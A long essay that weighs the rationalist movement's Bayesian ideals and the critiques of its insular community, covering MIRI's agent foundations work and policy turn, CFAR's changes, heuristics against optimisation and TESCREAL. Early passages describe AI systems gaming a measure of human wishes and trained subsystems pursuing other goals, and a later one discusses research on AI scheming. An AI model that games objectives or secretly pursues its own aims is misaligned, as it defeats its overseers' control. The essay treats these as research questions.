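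Emmy has trouble even with simple choices. Suppose she can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, but not both. She knows her own program, which looks for proofs about what she would get from each choice and then acts on them. Suppose she proves the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." She then takes the $5. Since she never takes the $10, the second half of the statement is true in ordinary logic, where any "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So if she can prove the statement, it is true. Löb's theorem (1955) implies that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Emmy may therefore find the proof and leave the $10 on the table. Functional decision theory has the same gap.

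She also cannot hold a perfect model of the world, because she is part of it and smaller than it. Similarly, a map lying on the floor of a room cannot show every detail of the room, including the map itself.

If Emmy builds a more intelligent successor, she can't check all of its decisions in advance, because to do that she would have to be as intelligent as it is. She has to trust it for more general reasons. People who build a superintelligence will be in the same position. If they give it a measure of what they want, it may find ways to score highly that they would hate.

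Finally, Emmy's own parts might work against her. A process that searches for good solutions may produce something that does its own searching, but for a different goal. For example, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented contraception. Similarly, developers who train an AI to do well on a task might get a system that pursues something else.

This work clarified what people don't understand about agents, but it did not give engineers a way to build a safe one. Critics can also point out that companies made AI much more capable by training large neural networks, without any theory of ideal agents. Supporters of agent foundations reply that this is what worries them, because developers who can make a system powerful without understanding it might still need to understand it to make it safe.

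### MIRI and CFAR change course

By 2020 MIRI had concluded that the mostly private research it began in 2017 had largely failed. In its January 2024 strategy update, it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that its priorities were now policy and public communication. It wanted governments to agree to stop developing the most advanced AI systems. The agent foundations team left MIRI later that year. Yudkowsky and Soares then made this case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A technical governance fellowship that MIRI planned for early 2026 shows how much its work had changed. *Open Thread 413*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists chips with cryptographic off switches and legal powers to monitor AI training among the possible subjects.

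MIRI gave up on finishing the mathematics in time, but it still claimed that a superintelligence would pursue goals of its own. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on coherence theorems than on an argument about training, which doesn't depend on Dutch book arguments. Developers reward a system for succeeding at difficult tasks, and a system that keeps working towards an outcome despite obstacles will succeed more often. But developers can't choose exactly which outcomes it comes to pursue.

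The new strategy is also in tension with Salamon's 2016 argument that the field needed better reasoning more than it needed supporters. A campaign for an international halt needs many supporters, most of whom will never study the details. The two views are compatible if the problem changed from finding a technical solution to gaining time to find one.

CFAR (2025) still describes itself as having played a significant part in forming the AI safety community, but its current programme does not work backwards from a desired outcome for AI, and it is not trying to recruit AI safety researchers or influence AI policy. In CFAR's update, Salamon gives several reasons for the change. She had been frightened about AI all the time and treated the workshops partly as a way to make progress on it. She was most interested in participants who had the mathematical skill and style of thought that suited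 MIRI, or who might donate or spread the community's ideas. She was too tired to take much interest in people who were good at making things or did research in unfamiliar ways. She thinks that she and other leaders narrowed the wider community as a result.

This is close to what the donor predicted in 2016, although Salamon is describing CFAR's earlier years as well as what came after the announcement. She now wants staff, participants and donors to judge CFAR by results they can see in the near or medium term, and not to make sacrifices for a distant effect on AI. She fears that people who get used to doing strange things with their minds because somebody says it will help with AI risk may later defer to a cult leader. She plans to close CFAR if it cannot keep to this principle.

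Salamon says her motives are partly about AI safety. One connection is that she thinks rationalists have tended to help AI companies. She hopes people who are used to checking whether they feel good about the results of their work will be less likely to help those companies, but says this is only a hope.

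## The case for many methods instead of one ideal

Salamon came to regret taking so little interest in people who did research in unfamiliar ways. The writer David Chapman thinks that most good thinking consists of such unfamiliar ways of working. He earned a PhD in AI at MIT and left the field when he decided it was a dead end. In 2013 he criticized LessWrong on his site, Meaningness. He liked much of what its members did, but his main complaint was that Bayes' rule solved only a small and easy part of the problem, not that the rule was wrong.

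LessWrong members kept asking him what he would use instead of Bayesianism. He answered "all of human intellectual effort" and described rationality as "a collection of methods" for figuring things out. Most of these methods are rules of thumb that work in some situations and fail in others.

### Framing the problem

Before applying Bayes' rule, a person needs a list of hypotheses and a way to recognise evidence. To make a decision, they also need a list of possible actions. The mammogram problem comes with all of this, so only the arithmetic is left. Chapman thinks getting a real problem into this form is often most of the work.

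Suppose a researcher wants to know what causes manic depression. Logically, any grain of sand in the universe could be the sole cause. Nobody could test all these hypotheses, but people rule them out with background knowledge rather than with Bayes' rule. The researcher also needs a useful vocabulary. "Sadness" probably lumps together several different things, while a list of every neuron's voltage makes billions of distinctions that don't matter.

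Chapman's best example comes from drug design, which he worked on in the early 1990s. A drug molecule works largely by fitting into a slot in a protein. Chemists usually described molecules by which atoms were bonded to which, and statistical models based on that description predicted the fit badly. Another group divided space into tiny cubes and recorded which ones lay inside the molecule, but cubes small enough to capture the shape were so numerous that the model started fitting noise. Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain instead measured the distance from each of several fixed points to the nearest part of the molecule's surface. Every number now carried information about the surface's shape, and the predictions improved dramatically.

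In his earlier work on robot planning, Chapman solved a problem of rationality without using probability. A robot that can lift only one block at a time has to put a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one. If it puts red on green first, it can no longer lift the green block. Researchers had written complicated planning programs that sometimes failed. After a year of false starts, Chapman found a simple algorithm and proved that it always worked. He says he was no cleverer than the others but happened to have studied the right kind of logic.

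He also proved that the general planning problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists don't expect anyone to find an efficient method for every case. Yet people get through their days without much trouble. Chapman and his colleague Phil Agre spent a couple of years watching how they do it, and decided that researchers had posed the wrong problem. Someone scrambling eggs doesn't need a complete plan, because they can look at the pan and see what to do next. Chapman and Agre wrote programs that worked the same way. The programs coped with random events and limited senses by checking what they needed to know, and their code contained no probabilities.

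Law-thinkers can accept all of these stories. Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* quotes an exchange in which CFAR co-founder Julia Galef told Chapman that there is one correct model in theory, that no single rule comes close to it in practice, and that people can look for collections of tricks that bring them closer. On this view, Jain's description of molecules was better because it led to more accurate predictions, which anyone could have measured without knowing how he thought of it. Similarly, a program can make good decisions without containing any probabilities, but probability theory still limits how well it can do on average with the information it has.

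This is a good answer to the charge that the ideal ignores other methods. It is less useful to a chemist who hasn't yet thought of measuring distances to the surface. Solomonoff induction never overlooks a computable hypothesis because it starts with all of them, but nobody can run it. Chapman also objects to Bayesians' claim that he must have used probabilities unconsciously during his year of work on planning. He compares this to explaining the Big Bang by saying that God did it. He is right that a method's success is not evidence that it used Bayes' rule internally, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require the method to have done so.

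### Blockhead and the ideal reasoner

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in *Against strong bayesianism*. He rejects "strong" Bayesianism, the view that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal behind all successful thought and should shape how people understand less capable minds, including humans and AI systems. He does not object to Bayesian statistics.

Ngo borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead is a machine that is only a gigantic lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table already lists the best action for every series of inputs the machine could receive in a million years. It would act exactly like an ideal superintelligence, but it would only be looking up rows. Even a table for 300 yes-or-no inputs would need 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ngo thinks it would obviously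 be a mistake to study Blockhead in order to understand advanced AI.

Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian has the same fault. A Solomonoff inductor works out how every possible universe would unfold and discards those that don't match what it has observed. Human thinking is largely a matter of choosing what to ignore, so the two activities may have little in common even if they would reach the same answers given infinite time. He concludes that people shouldn't expect to learn "much" about thinking from such an ideal.

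One reader replied that Carnot's limit doesn't describe how a car engine works either, but a good engine designer should still know it. Another pointed out sarcastically that Ngo's argument would also rule out much of physics and computer science. Thermodynamics often treats a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, and programmers compare algorithms by how they behave on unlimited amounts of data. A third reader agreed that such limits can be very useful, but wanted people to check that they are in each case. For instance, some methods for multiplying matrices are the fastest in theory but impractical for any matrix people actually use.

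The third reader seems right, because physicists can meaningfully estimate how far real things are from the limits they use successfully. A litre of air contains so many molecules that treating the number as infinite hardly changes the result of a calculation. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how far a person is from a Solomonoff inductor.

Ngo also doubts that "be more Bayesian" is clear advice. In a dialogue he wrote, Alice tries to follow it literally. Ideal Bayesians consider every hypothesis, so she asks whether she should spend her time considering evil demons. Ideal Bayesians also learn nothing extra by making predictions in advance, so she asks whether she can stop testing her beliefs that way. Bob, a Bayesian, keeps telling her not to be silly, and eventually recommends starting from base rates, thinking in degrees of belief, and changing one's mind when the evidence changes.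 Alice answers that people who reject Bayesianism give much the same advice.

Law-thinkers would say that Alice makes the mistake Yudkowsky warned about, treating an ideal as a recipe. She cannot expect to benefit from imitating one feature of an unlimited reasoner while she lacks the others. But Bob then needs some other way to decide which features to imitate, and he mostly uses common sense. Ngo thinks each piece of Bob's advice would be just as useful, and better justified, if people judged it separately.

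### Good enough

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had raised a related problem in the 1950s. Economists assumed that people choose the best of all their options. Simon argued that people usually don't know all their options and couldn't compare them if they did. He called the study of good choices under such limits bounded rationality. He said people often "satisfice", meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. Someone searching a haystack for a needle to sew on a button can stop at the first one sharp enough to sew with, and has no reason to look for the sharpest.

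Suppose someone is selling a house. One offer arrives each week, equally likely to be any amount between $200,000 and $300,000, and each week on the market costs $2,000. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer at once.

| Lowest acceptable offer | Average price | Average cost of waiting | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $275,000 | $4,000 | $271,000 |
| $280,000 | $290,000 | $10,000 | $280,000 |
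| $298,000 | $299,000 | $100,000 | $199,000 |

Simon's point is that holding out for nearly the best possible price is very costly. A law-thinker would add that there is a best choice for the lowest price to accept. If that price is r, waiting one more week raises the sale price by (300,000 − r)² / 200,000 on average. This equals the $2,000 cost of waiting when r is $280,000, and no other rule does better. So an expected-utility maximiser would satisfice here, with $280,000 as the lowest acceptable price.

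But the calculation needed the range of offers, their probabilities and the cost of waiting. A real seller may know none of these, and finding them out takes time. Simon thought people often start with a rough idea of what is good enough and adjust it, lowering the bar if few offers reach it. This is less efficient than using the correct bar from the start, but it doesn't require knowing the probabilities.

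### Simple rules and scarce data

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further than Simon and claims that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated methods, as well as easier to use. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment where people use it, so a rule can be rational in one environment but not in another.

One of his rules is take-the-best, whose policy, as the LessWrong summary *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* puts it, is "take the best, ignore the rest". Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger:

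1. If they have heard of only one of the cities, they choose that one.
2. If they have heard of both, they think of the most reliable clue they know, such as whether a city is the national capital.
3. If the clue favours one city, they choose it and stop.
4. Otherwise they go on to the next most reliable clue, and they guess if they run out.

Another rule, tallying, counts the clues in favour of each option, giving every clue equal weight. A statistician would estimate the best weight for each clue from past cases. Estimating weights usually works better with plenty of data, but with little data the estimates may mostly reflect chance.

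A standard result in statistics explains why. The average squared error of a prediction is the square of its bias, plus its variance, plus noise that no method can remove. Bias is how far a method is off on average, and variance is how much its answers vary from one sample to another. Suppose a fund's true average return is 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If an investor estimates the average from ten years of independent returns, the estimate has no bias but a variance of 20² / 10 = 40. Someone who ignores the data and always guesses 6% has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. The first investor would need more than 100 years of data to get a lower average squared error.

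Law-thinkers can reply that this explanation comes from probability theory, and that the person who ignores the data is relying on a strong prior. Tallying and take-the-best can be derived as Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors, so throwing away information is never an advantage in itself. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) builds the two rules into statistical models as priors. A model's predictions stay close to the simple rule when data are scarce, and move away from it as more data come in if the rule was wrong.

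### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

Gigerenzer likes to tell a story about Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for a method of finding the investment portfolio with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. When Markowitz invested for his own retirement, however, he split his money 50–50 between stocks and bonds because, he said, he wanted to avoid feeling stupid whichever way the market went.

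DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested whether investors lose anything by dividing their money equally. They compared this rule, known as 1/N, with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. One set covered sectors of the American stock market, and another covered eight national stock markets and a world index. Some models added Bayesian corrections for uncertainty to Markowitz's method, and others limited what the investor could hold.

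In a 2006 draft, *1/N*, researchers estimated a model's inputs from the previous 120 months of data, chose a portfolio, and recorded its return in the next month. They repeated this, moving forward one month at a time, until the data ran out. They judged the portfolios mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. They also measured how much trading each method required and the safe return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio.

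These are the monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets. The first column of figures shows what Markowitz's method would have achieved if the investor had known the averages and correlations for the whole period in advance.

| Dataset | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz in practice | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International markets | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
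| American stocks grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.18 |

In practice, the basic Markowitz method did worse than equal shares on every dataset reported, although optimising with hindsight beat equal shares easily. Some of the other models beat equal shares on particular datasets, but none of the 14 did so consistently.

The reason is that Markowitz's method treats estimates as facts. DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two assets that both return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first return at 9%, the method weights the assets in proportion to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91, because their standard deviations are equal. Scaled to total 100%, the weights are 635% and −535%, so the investor borrows and sells over five times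 their wealth in the second asset to buy more of the first. They still earn 8% on average, but the standard deviation rises from 20% to about 26%. With real data the weights were even more extreme, and some in the industry dataset exceeded a million per cent.

More data would help, but very slowly. Suppose the investor knows the risks and correlations of N assets and has to estimate only their average returns from M months of data. The draft proves that equal shares do better on average when

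N / M > S² − E²,

where S is the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and E is that of the equal one. If S is 0.15, E is 0.12 and there are 25 assets, optimising needs at least 25 / (0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months. This is more than 250 years. Using figures based on the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues put the requirement at about 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50.

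In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins describes an objection by Kritzman, Page and Turkington that no sensible investor would forecast returns this way. In February 2009, the previous five years of data implied that American stocks would lose 5.66% a year while bonds returned about 3%. Nobody who believed this would hold stocks. When the critics used longer histories, or made up plausible returns, optimised portfolios beat equal shares. Collins, who used to tell Gigerenzer's version of the story, concluded that he should stop saying optimisation needs 500 years of data. He also noted evidence that many reported successes of optimisation came from researchers trying many methods and reporting the ones that worked.

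The main finding has held up fairly well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. More methods beat equal shares on particular datasets, but none did so on all. Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal shares on one dataset, and 0.06 against 0.22 on another. To choose the better method, an investor would have had to know in advance which kind of market they were in.

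Law-thinkers can read the study as showing what happens when people mistake a recipe for the ideal. An ideal agent would never treat ten years of returns as certain knowledge. The formula above is also law-thinking, since it uses expected utility to work out when a simple rule should win. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but it doesn't help the investor much. Experts designed several of the failed models to handle uncertainty in a Bayesian way, and it is easier to say afterwards that they should have used a better prior than to choose one beforehand.

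Equal shares have a problem too, because the investor has to decide what counts as one asset. With three stock funds and two bond funds, an investor could put a fifth in each fund and hold 60% in stocks, or could treat stocks and bonds as two assets and hold 50% in stocks. The rule doesn't specify which division to use, so even the simplest method depends on how a person frames the problem.

### Counting the cost of thinking

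The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths try to combine Simon's limits with a mathematical optimum. In their resource-rational analysis, the best strategy for a person is the one, among those their brain can carry out, with the highest

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

A researcher first works out what problem a mental ability solves, then lists strategies the brain might use and how much time and effort each would take. Next, the researcher calculates which strategy is best and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

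For example, suppose a commuter has two routes to work, one of which is faster on 70% of days, but can't remember which. They can recall past days at random and take the route that was faster on most of them. Someone who recalls one day picks the better route 70% of the time, so they have the faster journey on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of days. If recalling a day costs as much as losing two percentage points, the results are:

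| Days recalled | Chance of the faster journey | After the cost of recalling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 61% | 55% |
| 5 | 63% | 53% |

The commuter should recall a single day and go. This looks like a careless habit of judging from one example if we compare the commuter to an agent whose memory is unlimited and takes no effort to use.

Lieder and Griffiths explain some well-known biases in a similar way. For example, when people estimate a number, they often start from a figure they have in mind and don't adjust it enough. Adjusting it further takes time, so stopping early can be worthwhile. In experiments that Lieder and Griffiths ran with colleagues, people stayed closer to the starting figure when taking longer was heavily penalized and moved further from it when mistakes were heavily penalized.

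This approach answers Simon's objection while keeping expected utility, so law-thinkers can welcome it. It also gives people a standard they could meet. But almost any behaviour is optimal under some assumption about how much time and effort thinking takes, so researchers have to measure these separately rather than choose whichever values fit the behaviour. Finding the best strategy can also be harder than solving the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths leave that calculation to the researcher, and suppose that evolution and learning have brought people reasonably close to the answer. Someone who wants to think better still has to find the best strategy for themselves.

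### Karnofsky's pros and cons

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has tried to use the ideal in his own decisions. In *Bayesian Mindset*, he describes writing down probabilities and values and using them to decide. For example, if travel insurance costs $10 and he has a 1% chance of using it to get a $500 fare refunded, it is worth about $5 to him, so he shouldn't buy it.

A harder decision was whether to see two friends indoors in February 2021. He put his chance of catching COVID-19 there at 1 in 2,000. Allowing for death, long illness and a couple of bad weeks, he estimated that catching it would be as bad as losing 80 days of life. The expected loss from the visit was therefore 80 / 2,000 of a day, or about an hour. Most people he knew were either extremely cautious or extremely carefree, and he thought a calculation like this was much better than either approach.

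Karnofsky says the habit has made him quicker to notice when two people are talking past each other. He also almost never rules out a possibility that someone is arguing for. He thinks the method works best for important decisions with a fairly clear goal, where the usual rules of thumb don't help. It is especially useful when the numbers are too large for intuition, as in a choice between helping 10,000 people and helping 12,000.

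Karnofsky also lists drawbacks. People who think this way can neglect anything hard to put into numbers. For instance, someone may have careful reasons for giving an employee two bosses, while a colleague feels sure it will go wrong but can't say how. The colleague could easily be right. People also give something a 1% chance "just because who knows", then devote themselves to it because it would matter so much if it happened. Some people achieve a lot by being overconfident, or by backing someone talented without any idea where it will lead. Karnofsky thinks Bayesians learn little from such people if they insist on asking what probabilities would justify that behaviour.

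Karnofsky calls himself an enthusiastic advocate of the method, but says it has "little evidence behind it and a thin track record". He wants people to treat it as an interesting experiment, not as the correct way to make decisions. This is close to Chapman's view of Bayesian methods as one tool among many. Unlike Chapman, Karnofsky thinks the theory behind the method is solid.

### A standard nobody can meet

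Much of the argument between the two sides comes from misunderstanding. Yudkowsky accepts that people need many tools and doesn't want them to do Bayesian calculations all day. Chapman doesn't think that all ways of reasoning are equally good. When Galef explained that an ideal need not be a recipe, Chapman said the distinction might be the key to the dispute. He suggested that they might disagree about whether it is good to have a standard of reasoning that nobody could meet.

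Yudkowsky thinks having an ideal is good because people who know that a better answer exists will look for it. He admits that an ideal can also mislead them. Someone who wants neater mathematics might assume that mortgage investments rise and fall independently, prove from this that the safest ones will almost never fail, and bankrupt their firm. He considers this a reason to lecture certain people about using more tools, but not for everyone to give up ideals.

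Two people who commented on Ngo's post had opposite experiences of using Bayesian reasoning at work. One had inherited a company's spelling and grammar checker, whose code was so tangled that nobody knew how it worked. They realised that it must be combining a prior with evidence, and noticed that two exponents which should have been equal were different. This led them to a mistake in how the company tested the program, and fixing it improved the results. They credited five of their seven biggest career successes to looking for Bayesian structure in this way. The other commenter had spent ten years as a data journalist, a job that is largely working out what is true from incomplete evidence, and had rarely found Bayesian calculation useful.

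The grammar checker was a statistical program, which may be why probability theory helped to repair it. It is less clear whether the ideal helps with less mathematical problems. Another commenter told Ngo that Bayes' theorem gives people a helpful framework for revising their beliefs. Ngo answered that people changed their minds in response to evidence long before Bayes. The commenter replied that they knew no better way to teach the basic ideas than to teach the theorem, and that the two might disagree about how well people could learn them without it. Somebody could test this by teaching one group the theorem and another group only the separate pieces of advice.

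## The case that the movement is narrow and reinforces its own beliefs

Chapman and Ngo criticise the rationalists' ideal of thought, while other critics focus on the community. They say that its members are too alike and all read the same things, that it reinforces its existing beliefs, and that groups on its edge have seriously harmed people. These charges need separate evidence, because a community of very similar people could still be right about AI, and a splinter group's crimes don't show what other rationalists read.

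### The same few books

In *Rat Traps*, Sheon Han describes discovering rationalist blogs in 2015, enjoying them and eventually tiring of them. Han thinks the bloggers rely on a "shadow canon" of books popular in Silicon Valley. It includes *Seeing Like a State* by the political scientist James C. Scott, *Reasons and Persons* by the philosopher Derek Parfit, and *Impro*, a book about improvised theatre. Otherwise, in Han's view, they mostly read one another, Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, and listen to a predictable set of podcasts.

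This list includes political science, moral philosophy and drama, so it doesn't support the common complaint that rationalists ignore the humanities and social science. Han complains instead that everyone has read the same books, often carelessly. Scott used "legibility" for the way governments simplify a society so that they can count and tax it, and Han says the word could now turn up in a sales plan for an AI gadget. Even Salamon's attempt to broaden CFAR draws on the canon, because she describes some of the new material as ways to be less "seeing like a state" when using rationality techniques.

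Han also discusses a post in which Yudkowsky doubts that a universal basic income would end severe poverty. Yudkowsky invents a country called Anoxistan and reasons about it step by step, replying to objections from unnamed friends, but he doesn't engage with the research on such schemes. Han thinks this style can be very satisfying but often leads Yudkowsky to rediscover what others already know. Han still rates the community's book reviews highly, and thinks rationalists do their best work on neglected practical topics such as container shipping.

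Reinvention also wastes effort in AI safety. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, academics who study how computers process language complain that newcomers to interpretability seldom engage with academic conferences and so "rediscover" existing methods.

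The neglect of practical trades is easier to establish, because Salamon has admitted it. CFAR's current list of questions includes what is known by people who keep hospitals running, research chemistry, make films or do odd jobs. It is too early to say whether CFAR will attract such people to its workshops or learn much from them.

In The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic*, the religion writer Tara Isabella Burton describes how a culture once devoted to reason turned partly to magic and spirituality. Many in it had hoped that clever people with the right mental tools could save the world. Some of them, now called postrationalists, came to think that the movement neglected parts of a good life that are hard to measure. One young man told Burton that he had been very depressed, and that reading Nietzsche "broke open a shell" in his heart. Disappointed people don't represent the whole movement,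 but they are well placed to say what it failed to give them. Salamon's classes on "who-ness" seem to respond to a similar lack.

### Who belongs

Han calls the survey of Scott Alexander's readers the closest thing to a census of the movement. In 2024 about 35% of respondents called themselves liberal, 30% social democratic and 20% libertarian. Most of them therefore don't fit the movement's libertarian reputation, but their political range is still fairly narrow, with only about 15% left for conservatives and everyone else.

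The survey is weaker evidence about the people who run organisations, make grants or write most of the posts, because they may differ from the thousands who only read a blog. A 2013 survey of LessWrong users gives some evidence that many members arrived by the same route, since a quarter had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. AI safety researchers also cluster in London and the Bay Area. Transformer reports that some people in rationalist and effective altruist circles live with, date and talk online only to one another.

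The movement's tolerance for offensive ideas may also affect who joins. In June 2020 Alexander deleted his blog because he expected *The New York Times* to publish his real name. In a *New Yorker* article about the dispute, *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley’s War Against the Media* (2020), Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote that rationalists had sheltered some "genuinely egregious ideas", including scientific racism and neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy. Rationalists usually answer that it is better to refute a vile idea in the open than to let it become forbidden knowledge. But people have less reason to join a discussion, even a polite one, about whether people of their race are less intelligent.

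Lewis-Kraus also wrote that rationalists, despite their interest in cognitive bias, saw "a darkly meaningful pattern" in the partly accidental events of the dispute. Some technology investors treated Alexander as a martyr in a struggle against everyone who decides what people may say. A group that interprets outside criticism this way will find it hard to learn from that criticism.

### The TESCREAL critique

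Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticize the values behind the movement. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these views concern using technology to transform humanity or protecting its distant future. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they came up with the term while Torres was editing a series of articles about eugenics.

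DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises how Gebru and Torres explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They trace much of the motive to a moral outlook that grew out of twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They say that tradition's racism, sexism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

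An idea's origins can't show that it is false. Eugenicists such as Francis Galton and Karl Pearson helped to found modern statistics, and statisticians still use the correlation coefficient they developed. To show that the eugenicists' attitudes survive in the movement, Gebru and Torres need evidence about its current members. Lewis-Kraus provides some, but it mostly concerns what rationalists are willing to discuss, which may differ from what they believe.

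The acronym also groups together people with opposite aims. Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, while MIRI wants governments to stop the most advanced projects. Torres accepts that accelerationists and effective altruists differ, but says "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It may help explain why both sides talk so much about the far future, but it is little help in predicting what they will want a government to do about AI this year.

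The complaint about accountability doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. A company that warns of a catastrophe and then presents itself as the only safe builder gives people a reason to trust it with more power. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calls this "safety-washing", so people can accept this part of the criticism without sharing Gebru and Torres's view of the movement.

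### How agreement can feed itself

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors study how people concerned about AI risk build and maintain a field. They describe these people as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

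The argument begins with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In their spare time they read safety papers posted on the same forums. Each step is sensible, but the student could take them all without meeting anyone who had thought equally hard about AI and come to a different conclusion.

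A community can become more unanimous even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 people discover LessWrong and 300 of them find the case for AI risk convincing. If 80% of those 300 stay, but only 10% of the other 700 do, the community will have 240 believers and 70 doubters, and the proportion who agree will have risen from 30% to 77%. This rise would happen whether the argument was good or bad, though a newcomer might take it as a sign that informed people tend to be convinced.

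Real groups also have reasons to choose people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, told Transformer that a stranger's application creates extra work because he has to vet the person. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, researchers have to earn the trust of existing members. They can do this by posting good alignment work on LessWrong, but working on alignment professionally isn't enough. These rules keep out a lot of bad work, and probably some good work by people who think differently.

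Money and friendship make it harder to change one's mind later. Coefficient Giving has spent over $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for advanced AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano founded that centre after working at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's interviewees thought people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. But a researcher who began to doubt the risk might have to disappoint their employer, funder, housemates and partner. If they keep quiet, their colleagues will overestimate how many people agree with them.

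Outsiders who want to object have to learn the movement's vocabulary first. Rationalists talk about "inferential distance", the gap between what a speaker and a listener take for granted, and "ugh fields", subjects that people avoid because thinking about them is unpleasant. These terms are useful among people who know them. But a critic may have to read several long essays before anyone takes their objection seriously, and most critics don't have time for that.

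Some safety researchers outside universities also don't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked why, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion.

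Urgency gives people a reason to skip outside checks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. If he is right about the pace, waiting for reviewers has a real downside. But if the community has overestimated the danger, hurrying makes the mistake harder to notice. In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says the field sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency. The episode traces much of this to American fear that China will build AGI first. That explanation fits companies in a race better than it fits MIRI, which wants an international halt.

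Some researchers worry that these pressures already affect experiments. They compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and were too ready to see it. Safety researchers who expect AI to go rogue could make the same mistake, especially as a small, tight-knit group wrote most of the scheming studies. The critics take the risk seriously and want more rigorous experiments.

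Academic publishing is not a neutral alternative. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Justin Hendrix (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue containing Ahmed's study and argue that a few industrialists' power, wealth and ideology limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. Overworked reviewers have also begun using ChatGPT to review papers. Forum discussions can be faster and more detailed than peer review, but they often lack a reader who knows the subject, doesn't share the writers' fears and has a duty to look for mistakes.

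### What Salamon says happened at CFAR

Salamon's account of CFAR between 2012 and 2020 is the best evidence from an insider for these loops. She now thinks she judged which guests mattered by working backwards from AI risk in an "excessively narrow" way, and that the alumni came to judge people the same way. She contrasts the result with the community around Overcoming Bias from 2007 to 2011, which she remembers as deeply engaged without being a "school of thought".

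Many guests, and some of the staff, wanted CFAR to make the guests more rational so that they could be better effective altruists. Salamon now thinks this encouraged guests to expect someone to do something to them. She also thinks the instructors claimed more authority than they deserved. Many guests told her that at the workshops they had made friends for the first time since finishing college, a decade or more earlier. These friendships were one of CFAR's successes, but friendship can also make people reluctant to question their group's beliefs.

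More troubling, by her account, she would "freak out" between 2014 and 2020 when a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she thought many staff would lose morale if even a small minority said it was on the wrong path. She used to present CFAR as run in the best or most rational way, so whenever someone suggested an improvement, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it, or prevent similar criticism in future, for example by withholding information about CFAR's plans. This made some evidence harder to obtain, even though CFAR taught people to welcome evidence.

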